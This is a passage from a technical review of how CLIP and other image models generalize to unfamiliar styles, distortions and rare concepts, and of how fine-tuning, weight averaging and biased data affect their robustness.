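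The more careful pruning left most of that stock in place. Afterwards, LAION still held 8.9 million images whose similarity to a sketch came within 10% of the cut-off, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that CLIP's performance owes more to the scale and diversity of its data than to high similarity with the test sets. Their experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. For a test sketch of a dog, as they acknowledged, the pruning removed very similar dog sketches but kept sketches of cats and chairs. CLIP could have learned from those which details a sketch leaves out.

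### Removing a whole style

Domain contamination occurs when training data includes the style a test was meant to hold out, even if it contains no copies of the test images. Largely the same group set out to measure its effect in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They sorted 19,000 random LAION images by hand into photographs, renditions and ambiguous cases such as collages. They judged mainly by texture, which photographs preserve in fine detail and renditions usually flatten or simplify. They then used 13,000 of these labels to train classifiers to sort the other images automatically.

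At least 7.9% of the 200 million LAION images, or about 16 million, are renditions such as drawings and paintings, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training images. At least 11 million renditions remained after the earlier pruning experiment, so the model trained on the pruned data still saw most of them, though not the closest look-alikes to the test images.

To get cleaner data, the group kept only images that the classifiers labelled with high confidence, with a threshold at which 98% of the labels were right on a validation set. This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million photographs, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions. They cleaned the test sets the same way, because those also mixed styles. In a hand-labelled sample of 1,000 images from ImageNet-R, for example, 22 were photographs and 119 were ambiguous.

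The group then trained CLIP from scratch on LAION-Natural and on other sets of 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy on five cleaned test sets of photographs and seven of renditions.

| Training data | Photographs (%) | Renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| Photographs, 13 million replaced with renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
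| Photographs, 16 million replaced with renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |

A CLIP model trained only on photographs was less than half as accurate on renditions as a model trained on a random sample. The group repeated this comparison with 4 to 57 million images, and adding photographs did not close the gap. On most rendition sets, the photo-only model's accuracy stayed at about 0.4 times the other model's.

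CLIP did nearly as well on renditions when trained on the random sample as when trained on the mixture with 13 million renditions, although the random sample contained only 4.5 to 8 million by the classifiers' estimate. The sample also contained many ambiguous images, such as photographs with large stylized elements, which may have taught CLIP something about renditions.

CLIP does learn something about drawings from photographs. Models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. The photo-only model's 17.8% accuracy is also well above chance, which is below 1% on these tests. Some of that accuracy may come from renditions that the classifier missed, since even 2% of 57 million images is more than a million.

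### Is the robustness an illusion?

The group concludes that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". For renditions, this is close to right. The photo-only model's effective robustness on sketches and renditions was much closer to that of ImageNet models than to that of CLIP models trained on renditions, so most of CLIP's apparent ability to handle an unfamiliar style came from training on that style.

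On the photograph tests in the same experiment (ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A), however, the photo-only model had about the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION data. Exposure to drawings therefore can't explain CLIP's gains on those tests, and the experiment doesn't show that the gains are illusory.

The experiment doesn't show that the gains on photographs are real generalization either. LAION-Natural excludes renditions, but it may include photographs of frying pans on beds or chairs seen from below, the kind of picture ObjectNet's makers asked people to take. To find out whether such pictures explain the gain on ObjectNet, researchers would have to remove them and train again. They would need to decide which photographs count as ObjectNet-like, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues had already pointed out that a similar boundary is unclear for ImageNet-A. Exposure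 is therefore a plausible explanation, but nobody has tested it in this way.

The evidence on renditions is also limited to one pair of domains and one size of image network, a ViT-B/32. The group did not control which objects appeared in LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition, so the two sets may differ in content as well as style. They expect the result to hold for larger datasets because the ratio was so stable, but their largest training set was one-seventh the size of OpenAI's.

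*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that web-scale training has probably exposed CLIP to most existing test domains, and calls for harder tests on data that are new to the model. The artificial distortions that Li and colleagues designed are one such test. To check that the distortions were unfamiliar, they compared the feature vectors of distorted images with those of LAION images, using a standard measure of the distance between two collections. The distance from LAION was about 70 for their distortions and 40 for the older noise and blur tests.

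Li and colleagues found that, as with renditions, a large CLIP-based model had some ability to handle unfamiliar distorted images, and exposure to the distortions greatly improved its accuracy. Without that exposure, it identified 45% of the mosaics and 51% of the images redrawn as bent vertical lines, where guessing among the 16 categories would give about 6%. After training on those exact distortions, it identified 81% and 94%. The model was already almost perfect on undistorted images, so the gain came mainly from practice with the distortions rather than the categories. Li and colleagues suspect that it learned cues specific to the distortions.

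### How often a concept appears

Exposure to the object in an image may matter as much as exposure to the image's style. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, mostly class names and nouns from captions. They counted how often each concept appeared in web datasets of 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs. A pair counted only if the caption contained the word and an image-tagging program found the concept in the picture.

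They found that CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on a concept rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of its frequency n:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(n)

Each tenfold increase in examples adds about the same number of points. If that number were 10, going from 100 to 1,000 examples would add 10 points, and the next 10 points would take another 9,000 examples. The trend appeared across model sizes and datasets. It persisted when the researchers removed the 50 million LAION images most similar to the test sets, although accuracy fell substantially. It also appeared in models trained only on computer-generated images and captions.

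This trend makes rare concepts a serious weakness, and most concepts are rare. More than two-thirds of those in the classification tests hardly appeared in the training data. Switching to another web dataset would not help much, because the same concepts tend to be rare in all of them. The "Let It Wag!" test covers 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. The gap was smaller for the more capable models, which gained about 1.6 points on the rare concepts for each point they gained on ImageNet.

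Udandarao and colleagues infer that better zero-shot performance requires exponentially more data. But their trend compares different concepts, and rare ones may be harder for other reasons. A wormsnake, for example, has more lookalikes than a pizza. A better test would vary how often a model sees the same concepts. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) trained a model on 400 million LAION pairs and sampled rare concepts more often. On rare ImageNet classes, the model did better than a comparison model that had seen twice as many samples in total, and it lost almost nothing on common ones.

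Frequency is therefore probably part of the cause, but it does not determine accuracy on its own. Some common classes in the same experiment had low accuracy. Conversely, CLIP often recognized kuvasz dogs, for example, even though no training caption matched the breed's name.

Counting examples also doesn't measure how well a model learned from them. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, fine-tuned CLIP models on some styles of image and tested them on another. The similarity of a test image to its nearest LAION image predicted accuracy only weakly. A much better predictor was how closely the image's vector matched the vector of its class name before fine-tuning. Accuracy was nearly perfect when the match was good and could be almost zero when it was poor.

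Teterwak and colleagues conclude that similar images in the pretraining data are not enough, and that the model must also have learned them well. This conclusion is compatible with exposure as an explanation. CLIP classifies images by comparing these same vectors, so a good match mostly means that CLIP could already recognize the image. The match doesn't explain why CLIP could do so, and Teterwak and colleagues make no assumption about the reason.

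### New combinations of familiar objects

Even if a model needs examples of each object, it may not need examples of every scene. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) selected test images and captions whose objects had each appeared in a model's training data, but never all together. This tests compositional generalization, the ability to handle a new combination of elements that were each seen separately in training.

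One task was to find the picture that matches a caption. Depending on the training set, 17% to 44% of the examples contained a new combination. CLIP placed the right picture among its top ten about as often for new combinations as for familiar ones. In the reverse task, finding the caption for a picture, it did slightly worse on new combinations than on familiar ones.

The group could predict success from the frequencies of the separate objects, f₁ to fₙ, by taking their geometric mean:

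f_avg = (f₁ · f₂ · … · fₙ)^(1/n)

If one object appears 10,000 times in the training data and another appears 100 times, the geometric mean is 1,000, far below the ordinary average of 5,050, so the predicted success is the same as for two objects that each appear 1,000 times. Rare objects therefore limit performance on the combination, and Wiedemer and colleagues recommend balancing how often each object appears in training.

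Some of these combinations may have appeared in the training data, because an object counted as present only if the caption mentioned it. A photograph of a dog beside a kettle would not count as showing both if its caption mentioned only the dog. The task is also fairly easy, because a model can often find the right picture by recognizing each object separately, without understanding how they relate. The results are good evidence that CLIP can recognize familiar objects in unfamiliar combinations, but they don't cover harder tasks such as matching several objects with their colours.

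*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* reports that adding a style to the training data does not always help CLIP recognize classes it never saw in that style. This finding affects how to interpret the pruning experiment, in which CLIP still recognized 45% of sketches after the images most similar to them were removed from its training data. To recognize a sketch of a dog, for example, CLIP may have combined what it learned from photographs of dogs and sketches of other things, or relied on the less similar sketches of dogs that remained.

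## Can diverse training reach a kind of image that was left out?

Diverse training can help a model partly generalize to a style it never saw, but how well depends on the style. The most direct test is *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, by Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025). Web datasets already contain many sketches, so Kempf and colleagues built smaller training sets, controlled which classes appeared in which style, and trained CLIP from scratch on each set.

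### Four training mixtures

Suppose the test is to recognize sketches of dogs. The four mixtures then contain:

- **Photographs only:** photographs of cats and dogs.
- **Other styles:** photographs, clip art and paintings of cats and dogs, but no sketches.
- **Photographs and some sketches:** photographs of cats and dogs, and sketches of cats.
- **Other styles and some sketches:** photographs, clip art and paintings of cats and dogs, and sketches of cats.

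A model that passes the test after training only on other styles shows domain generalization, the ability to handle a style with no training examples. If the training data included sketched cats, passing shows compositional generalization instead.

Kempf and colleagues used ImageNet-Captions, which is mostly photographs, and DomainNet, which has 345 classes in six styles: photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraw" (very simple line doodles). They took each of the five non-photographic styles in turn as the test style and left its images of 15 classes, such as banana, lion and traffic light, out of training. The training mixtures with "some" of the test style included its other 330 classes. In the test, the model chose among all 345 class names, so guessing would give 0.3% accuracy. The mixtures were similar in size, so the more varied ones did not simply have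 more images.

The table shows percentage accuracy on the 15 classes in each test style, averaged over three training runs. In the last row, the most varied mixture also includes the held-back classes, to estimate the best achievable result.

| Training data | Sketches | Clip art | Infographics | Paintings | Quickdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5 | 20.3 | 11.8 | 34.1 | 0.8 |
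| Other styles | 30.1 | 27.4 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 4.8 |
| Photographs and some of the test style | 19.2 | 17.1 | 10.8 | 31.4 | 2.0 |
| Other styles and some of the test style | 28.1 | 27.6 | 12.7 | 34.6 | 1.7 |
| Other styles and all of the test style | 44.3 | 36.6 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 51.5 |

### How much variety helps

Adding other styles raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%, about 43% of the way to the 44.3% that the model reached when sketches were included in training. The result for clip art is almost the same. CLIP had also done badly on renditions after web-scale training on photographs alone. The new result shows that adding other styles can help even when the test style is left out.

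The benefit was small for infographics and absent for paintings, perhaps because paintings already look a lot like photographs. The estimate of the best achievable result is also a little low. A model trained on photographs and all the sketches, without the other styles, reached 50.3%, probably because leaving out those styles makes room for more sketches in a mixture of fixed size. Relative to 50.3%, diverse training closed only a third of the gap.

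Kempf and colleagues also added the styles to the training data one at a time. Clip art and paintings improved accuracy on sketches the most, while infographics and doodles had little effect or slightly lowered it. Sketches helped most with clip art. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' toy model, in which the benefit depends on how closely the training data resembles the test data. When Kempf and colleagues gradually added the held-back sketches, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number added and reached its maximum only once all of them were included.

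Web-scale pretraining leaves a similar gap. Teterwak and colleagues also tested CLIP on just the images whose vectors matched their class names poorly, and it classified 48.1% of them correctly zero-shot. The best methods for fine-tuning on other styles or locations reached about 57%, compared with 75.8% when fine-tuning included the test style or location. Choosing images that CLIP matched poorly lowers the zero-shot figure, so fine-tuning on other styles or locations may add less than the 9-point difference suggests.

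### Why some exposure can be worse than none

Surprisingly, adding sketches of 330 classes to training on other styles did not help the model with sketches of the other 15 classes. It scored 28.1% with them and 30.1% without any sketches. The two-point loss could be chance, since results varied by about a point between runs, and partial exposure gave slightly better results on clip art and paintings.

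Kempf and colleagues suspected that models were learning a shortcut. If every sketch in training shows a cat, a model can learn that sketches are always cats and then label a sketched dog as a cat, even though it recognizes dogs in photographs. To test this, they replaced the training sketches with ImageNet-Sketch images from classes outside the 345 possible answers. Accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9%, and from 19.2% to 27.1% in the mixture without other styles, so a model can evidently learn a good deal about sketches from sketches of unrelated things.

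The replacement sketches came from a different collection, which might have been better for other reasons, so the group kept these sketches and varied how many of the original 330 classes appeared beside them. Accuracy mostly rose as that number fell, which supports the shortcut explanation. But the model may still associate sketches with the classes it saw, and be unable to give those answers only because the test does not offer them.

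*Target Domain Data induces Negative Transfer in Mixed Domain Training* (Banatt, Rajendran and Packer, 2023) reports a starker case. A small network trained on red handwritten digits from 5 to 9 recognized 97.2% of green ones. When the training set also included green digits from 0 to 4, the network recognized none of the green digits from 5 to 9. Every green digit in training was below 5, so the network used the colour to rule out 5 to 9.

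Banatt and colleagues found the same effect with real images. A network trained on photographs of four classes recognized 65.4% of sketches of those classes, but only 0.4% when the training set also included sketches of three other classes. Adding those three classes in a style other than the test style usually did little harm, so the extra classes alone can't explain the drop. They also tried seven training methods meant to improve generalization. The best reduced the average accuracy loss from about 32 points to 12, but it required knowing each image's style.

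These failures need not mean that the network has lost the ability to recognize the missing classes. In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an ImageNet classifier on renditions or sketches of half its classes. Accuracy on the other half, in the same style, fell from 23.8% to 3.5%. But when they assigned each image to the class with the nearest average feature vector, instead of using the network's own prediction, accuracy on the absent classes rose from 32.5% before fine-tuning to 50.5% after. The features had improved, and accuracy had dropped because the network gave inflated scores to the classes in the fine-tuning data.

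A simple correction is to add the same constant to the score of every absent class. Mai and colleagues estimated the constant in two ways, without using images of the absent classes. One raised accuracy on those classes to 30.5% with almost no loss on the fine-tuned classes, while the other raised it to 54.0% but lowered accuracy on the fine-tuned classes by 21 points. If the shortcut in CLIP is a similar bias, it may be repairable too, but the correction requires a list of which classes were missing in which style, and nobody has one for a web dataset.

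Broader training data may also weaken the shortcut. When Kempf and colleagues replaced ImageNet-Captions with about ten million web images, the model trained on other styles scored 51.7% with some sketches added and 51.2% without them. The web images already included many sketches, probably including some of the held-back classes. Even so, when the other DomainNet styles were left out, adding sketches of 330 classes lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 41.7%. If trained behavior works the same way, exposing an AI system to only some kinds of high-stakes situation could also teach it a false rule about the rest.

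### Do ordinary classifiers benefit too?

Ordinary classifiers also benefit from variety. When Kempf and colleagues ran a version of the experiment with class labels instead of captions, adding other styles raised accuracy from 15.0% to 27.4% on sketches and from 17.6% to 30.8% on clip art. This agrees with Fang and colleagues' view that the images matter more than the language.

The group concludes that CLIP is still slightly more robust, and suggests that its richer captions are the reason. The conclusion is based on effective robustness, which takes ordinary accuracy into account. When the test style was left out completely, CLIP had the higher raw score on sketches, but the classifiers scored higher on the other four styles.

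CLIP's advantage is clearest when the training data includes images in the test style for only some classes. Adding these images lowered the classifiers' accuracy from 27.4% to 22.2% on sketches and from 35.7% to 28.6% on paintings, while CLIP's changed little. This may be because CLIP is less biased towards common classes, which Wen and colleagues traced to its training task.

### Why doodles fail

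Variety hardly helped with quickdraw. A model trained on every other style recognized 4.8% of the doodles, compared with 51.5% for a model trained on doodles of the same classes. So the doodles are recognizable, but the seen-class shortcut can't be the whole explanation, because the first model was not trained on any doodles. *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (2025) reports that web-pretrained CLIP is also weaker on quickdraw. In *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026), training on computer-generated images in the test style helped with other styles but only a little with quickdraw, probably because the generator could not produce such simple drawings.

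Kempf and colleagues first blamed their captions, half of which named the style, as in "a doodle of a lion". CLIP's final vectors for doodles formed a separate cluster, so the group trained a new model with neutral captions such as "an image of a lion". The new model's doodle vectors mixed with those of other images, but accuracy on the unseen classes fell from 1.7% to 0.7%. Because similar final vectors were not enough, the group then examined the layers that produce them.

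They measured representational similarity, meaning how alike a layer's arrangement of the classes is in two styles. For each style, they averaged the layer's vectors for each class and recorded how similar every pair of classes was. This gives one table of similarities, K, for the first style and another, L, for the second. The score is

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

where HSIC measures how strongly two tables vary together. The score is close to 1 if, for example, lions lie near tigers and far from tractors in both styles.

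Two styles could have similar arrangements even if the network computes them differently. The group therefore introduced a measure of mechanistic similarity, which compares circuits, the connected parts of a network that carry out a particular task:

1. For each class in each style, they estimated how much the class's score would change if a given neuron's output were zero.
2. They kept the 10% of neurons in each layer with the largest effects, and the three strongest connections into each from earlier neurons. These form the circuit.
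3. They compared the circuits for the same class in different styles, using the share of neurons in common and a score from 0 to 1 for how similar the connections are.

Quickdraw was the least similar to the other styles on every measure. Its connection score was 0.218, against an average of 0.268 for the others. Infographics, where variety also helped little, had the next lowest score, 0.246. The group thinks CLIP handles doodles with partly separate circuits, which work for classes it has seen as doodles but make little use of what it learned about lions from photographs.

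Where variety did help, CLIP shared more features between styles. Kempf and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a vector down into a few active features, to list the most important features of each class. Training on other styles raised the overlap in these features between styles by 7.1 percentage points for clip art and 4.1 for sketches. All this evidence is correlational, because they did not change the amount of sharing directly to see whether accuracy also changed.

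### What a model needs for new combinations

Experiments with simpler images suggest that sharing is more useful when attributes appear in many different pairings. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained networks on images that varied in two attributes, such as colour and shape, and tested them on new pairings. With four times as many images of the same pairings, accuracy was still 60 to 80 points lower on new pairings than on those in training. Adding more pairings worked much better. When training included more than about three-quarters of the possible pairings, accuracy on the rest exceeded 90% on most of the datasets.

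At that stage the networks' features had become nearly additive, so that

vector(red square) ≈ vector(red) + vector(square)

Uselis and colleagues prove that if features are exactly additive and the attribute vectors are sufficiently independent, two pairings per colour and per shape are enough to learn a classifier that gets every other pairing right.

Real styles are harder. The most varied mixture in the CLIP experiment covered 2,055 of DomainNet's 2,070 pairings of class and style, but the model was still 16 points below the best achievable result on sketches and 50 points below it on doodles. A drawing style changes an object's outline, texture and detail together, so it is probably harder to separate from the object than a colour is. CLIP may handle new pairs of familiar objects so well because objects usually occupy separate parts of a picture. Wiedemer and colleagues expected that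 success to extend to new pairings of texture and shape, but they tested only objects.

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026), the same three researchers proved that, under idealized conditions, a model that handles every new combination of attributes must represent each image as a sum of vectors, one per attribute, with different attributes changing the sum in perpendicular directions. They found that CLIP, SigLIP and DINO only partly have this structure. Sums of attribute vectors explained roughly 40% to 60% of the variation in the models' features, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Models whose features were closer to such sums were also more accurate on unseen combinations.

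### A sign of robustness inside CLIP

Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, looked for signs of robustness that do not require any shifted images. They compared CLIP models that have high effective robustness on ImageNet's shifted test sets with less robust models of the same architectures. In many of the robust models, a few numbers in the image vector were far larger than the rest. They measured these outliers by kurtosis, the average over the vector's components hᵢ of

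((hᵢ − μ) / σ)⁴

where μ is the components' mean and σ their standard deviation. Kurtosis is about 3 for numbers that follow a bell curve. If one number in a thousand is large and the others are all equal, it is close to 1,000.

Kurtosis was well above 3 only in robust models. It stayed near 3 in classifiers trained on ImageNet and in CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions. Fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered kurtosis and removed the outliers, but the models kept some of their robustness, so low kurtosis doesn't prove that a model is fragile. Crabbé and colleagues suspect that large, varied training data produces both the outliers and the robustness. If so, kurtosis is a clue to how a model was trained, and creating outliers artificially would not make the model robust.

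They also counted how many of 1,197 visual concepts, such as colours, materials and objects, they could detect in each model's features. The robust CLIP models encoded more concepts than ordinary classifiers, but so did some of the fragile models trained on ImageNet-Captions. Learning from captions seems to make a model encode more concepts without making it more robust.

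## What happens to robustness when a pretrained model is trained further?

Further training on a narrower dataset usually removes much of a pretrained model's effective robustness. Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model before deploying it, so zero-shot CLIP's large gains in effective robustness matter for most deployed systems only if they remain after fine-tuning.

### CLIP after training on ImageNet

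To adapt CLIP to ImageNet, Radford and colleagues kept its image network fixed and trained a new last layer on ImageNet's labelled photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, from 76.2% to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the seven natural shifts fell slightly. Accuracy clearly improved only on ImageNetV2, by 5.8 points. It fell by 4.7 points on renditions, 3.8 on ObjectNet, 2.8 on sketches and 1.9 on ImageNet-A, and hardly changed on the video frames.

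These losses are small, but CLIP lost nearly all of its effective robustness, because the baseline predicts much higher accuracy on the shifts for a model with 85.4% on ImageNet. On ImageNetV2, the trend that Recht and colleagues found predicts about 64% before the extra training and 75% after it. CLIP's ρ there fell from about 6 points to about 1, even though its accuracy rose. The adapted model is still the better choice for sorting ordinary photographs. But its accuracy didn't improve on most of the shifts, even though it gained as much on ImageNet as the field had in roughly three years.

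Radford and colleagues also trained the last layer on 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 images per class. Effective robustness shrank as the number of images grew, though a little remained even with the whole training set. With 16 images per class, the classifier matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was clearly less robust. A rising baseline can't explain this difference, because the two had the same ImageNet accuracy. Learning the classes from ImageNet's examples instead of their names reduced robustness somewhat.

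### The rise and fall of robustness during fine-tuning

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, measured effective robustness (ρ) after every pass through the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned some networks from ImageNet to CIFAR-10, and others from JFT, Google's collection of 300 million images, to ImageNet. In both cases ρ rose, peaked partway through and then declined. Networks that started from random weights had no significant ρ at any stage. By the end of fine-tuning, ρ was zero on ImageNetV2, though some remained on ObjectNet and renditions. Accuracy on both familiar and shifted images kept rising while ρ fell, so stopping at the peak would give a classifier with higher ρ but lower accuracy on both kinds of image.

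Larger networks and larger, more varied pretraining sets produced higher peak effective robustness. Training on ImageNet's 1,000 classes between broad pretraining and CIFAR-10 lowered the peak by about a point. Effective robustness did not require training on captions. A JFT model, tested without fine-tuning by matching JFT's class names to ImageNet's, had about as much effective robustness on ImageNetV2 as CLIP, though its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points lower.

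Robust models also made unusual predictions when their robustness peaked. Every baseline model misclassified the same 4.8% of ImageNet's test images, and the best robust model classified a tenth of those correctly. After full fine-tuning, the robust models' predictions were much more like those of other models.

Reducing how much a small network forgot of its pretraining task was evidently not enough to preserve its effective robustness during fine-tuning. The network was pretrained on ImageNet, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39% as it learned CIFAR-10. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data kept its ImageNet accuracy at 63%, but preserved no more effective robustness.

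### How fine-tuning can distort good features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, propose a more specific mechanism. Their model has two linear layers:

f(x) = v · (Bx)

The feature extractor B turns an input x into features, and the last layer v turns those features into an answer. Pretraining supplies a good B, while v starts with zero or random weights. One can then train v alone or fine-tune v and B together.

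Training on an example changes the feature extractor B only along the direction of that example's input. If the new inputs vary in only some directions, fine-tuning changes the features for those directions and leaves the rest unchanged. The head v adjusts to the changed features and no longer fits the unchanged ones.

In an invented example with two inputs, the true answer is 20x₁ + 20x₂, and pretraining supplies the feature 3x₁ + 3x₂, which is correct except for its scale. The model multiplies this feature by a weight v, and x₂ is zero in every fine-tuning example. Training v alone gives v = 20/3 and the right answer for every input. Full fine-tuning, which also changes the feature, starts from v = 0 and, in very small steps, ends with the feature 5x₁ + 3x₂ and v = 4. The model then computes 20x₁ + 12x₂, which fits the training data perfectly but is 40% too low when x₁ is zero and x₂ isn't.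 Stopping early doesn't help, because the coefficient on x₂ rises from 0 during training and never exceeds 12.

The example also suggests a remedy, training the last layer first and then fine-tuning everything. The first step brings v to 20/3, which leaves no training error, so fine-tuning does not change B. Kumar and colleagues tried all three methods on ten natural and constructed shifts, using several pretrained image networks, and averaged the accuracies.

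| Method | Familiar data (%) | Shifted data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune all layers | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Train the last layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Train the last layer, then all layers | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Full fine-tuning did better than training only the last layer on just two of the shifts, ImageNetV2 and a similar remake of CIFAR-10, where the new images closely resemble the old. Even with the stopping point chosen using the shifted test results, full fine-tuning reached 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for last-layer training.

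The evidence for the remedy is stronger than the evidence for the mechanism. In the theory, features for inputs unlike the training data don't move, but in one of the real networks, features of shifted images moved 89% as far as those of familiar ones. The theory also assumes that pretraining gave the model features that suit both kinds of data. With a weaker pretrained network, full fine-tuning could do better than last-layer training. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports the reverse of the earlier ranking in its comparison of seven methods, with 61% accuracy on shifted data for last-layer training and 73% for full fine-tuning.

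Distortion also cannot explain CLIP's loss of robustness in Radford and colleagues' experiment, because the image network was frozen. The loss came from what the last layer learned from ImageNet. Changing the features can add to this loss, and is also a concern for robot policies, whose developers often start from a pretrained vision-language model.

### Averaging the old and new weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found that much of the lost accuracy is easy to recover. They fine-tune a model as usual, then average each of its weights with the corresponding weight before fine-tuning:

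θ = (1 − α) · θ_pretrained + α · θ_fine-tuned

Setting α = 0 gives the zero-shot model, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. The result is a single network, so running it takes no extra compute. The table gives accuracies in percent for the largest CLIP model. The zero-shot scores differ slightly from the earlier ones because Wortsman and colleagues reran the tests.

| Model | ImageNet | Average of shifts | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Sketch |
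|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 73.4 | 70.5 | 69.1 | 77.7 | 89.0 | 60.9 |
| Last layer trained | 85.2 | 72.6 | 75.8 | 67.2 | 76.1 | 85.3 | 58.7 |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 | 76.8 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 79.8 | 57.9 |
| Weights averaged, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 | 79.5 | 71.1 | 79.9 | 89.4 | 64.7 |

The averaged model is more accurate than both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models on every test, including ImageNet. Its relative robustness compared with the fine-tuned model is 8.3 points. Its effective robustness (ρ) is also higher than the fine-tuned model's, but on some tests it remains below the zero-shot model's. On ImageNetV2, ρ measured against Recht and colleagues' trend is about 6 for the zero-shot model, 1 for the fine-tuned model and 3 for the averaged model.

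Averaging also beat ordinary fine-tuning by 3.5 points on satellite images and 6.2 points on camera-trap photographs, even though zero-shot CLIP scored below 30% on both. Setting α to 0.5 was close to the best choice in most experiments. This default is useful because ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to fine-tuning settings. Models trained with two different learning rates differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 on the shifted sets, so a developer who tests only on ImageNet could unknowingly pick the less robust model.

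When only the last layer has changed, averaging the weights of the fine-tuned and zero-shot models is the same as averaging their outputs. This works because the models make different mistakes, and each tends to be more confident where it is more accurate, which is ImageNet for the fine-tuned model and most shifted images for the zero-shot model. When the two disagree, the average usually follows the more confident model, which is usually right.

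This explanation doesn't carry over directly to a whole network, whose output isn't a simple sum of its weights. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starting points typically gives accuracy no better than chance. Fine-tuning, however, starts from the pretrained weights, and every point on the straight line between the old and new weights still seems to work well. Wortsman and colleagues observed this but could not explain it. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averages weights from early and late stages of fine-tuning, which gives a model that combines the variety of the early answers with the accuracy of the late ones.

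### New conditions or biased data?

Robustness that survives fine-tuning protects against only some kinds of failure. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) distinguishes failures to extrapolate beyond the fine-tuning data from failures caused by biases in that data. If all the training photographs of cats and dogs were taken by day, the model has to extrapolate to photographs taken at night. If 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors, the model can learn to rely on the setting, and it will fail when the proportions change, even though the training set contained every combination.

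Their argument for why pretraining helps only with extrapolation uses logistic regression, a classifier with a single layer of weights w. Suppose the fine-tuning inputs all lie in a subspace W, meaning that they vary in some directions and not in others. Each training step adds some multiple of the inputs to w, so it never changes the part of w that is perpendicular to W. Inside W, the training loss has one best solution, which gradient descent reaches from any starting point. The final weights are therefore

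w_final = w_data + (the part of w_start perpendicular to W)

where w_data depends only on the fine-tuning data. Pretraining enters through w_start, so it affects the model's answers only on inputs with some component outside W. On inputs inside W, including those where a bias is misleading, a pretrained model and one trained from scratch end up identical.

Kumar and colleagues start from the same fact, that training leaves directions unchanged if the training data doesn't use them. In a single layer, this preserves what the model learned in pretraining, but with a second layer on top, the preserved part can stop matching the parts that training changed.

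Deep networks may not behave like logistic regression, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested them on ImageNet altered in four ways. Two of the changes introduced nothing new at test time. In one, a colour tint matched the class in training but not in testing, and in the other, the classes appeared at different frequencies. The remaining two changes introduced a tint never seen in training and upside-down images. Fine-tuned models that had gone through broad pretraining showed substantial effective robustness to the unseen tint and the upside-down images, but almost none to the first two changes.

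For natural shifts, the team trained a classifier to identify test images that could be mistaken for ImageNet photographs. On sketches and renditions, 55 pretrained models had much higher effective robustness on the images that could not be mistaken for ImageNet photographs than on those that could. On ImageNetV2, none of the 55 had effective robustness above 1.8 points. The split is approximate because the classifier may miss differences that matter, but the pattern agrees with the controlled tests.

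If pretraining already enables a model to handle new conditions, the fine-tuning set can be small and narrow as long as it is unbiased. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. A model that uses gender as a cue for hair colour will do badly on blond men, so they scored models by their accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and hair colour. Fine-tuning CLIP on all of CelebA gave hardly any effective robustness. They then took 32 portraits of women and made a copy of each with the hair colour changed, so that hair was the main difference between the classes. Fine-tuning on these 64 images produced a model that was accurate and more robust than the one fine-tuned on the full dataset, even though the images included no men. Models trained from scratch on the same kind of data needed far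 more of it.

Hair colour is an easy case because a developer can identify the bias and edit it out. A team training an AI system to behave well may not know which cues separate its good examples from its bad ones, and more pretraining would not help the team find them.

### Imitation against reinforcement learning

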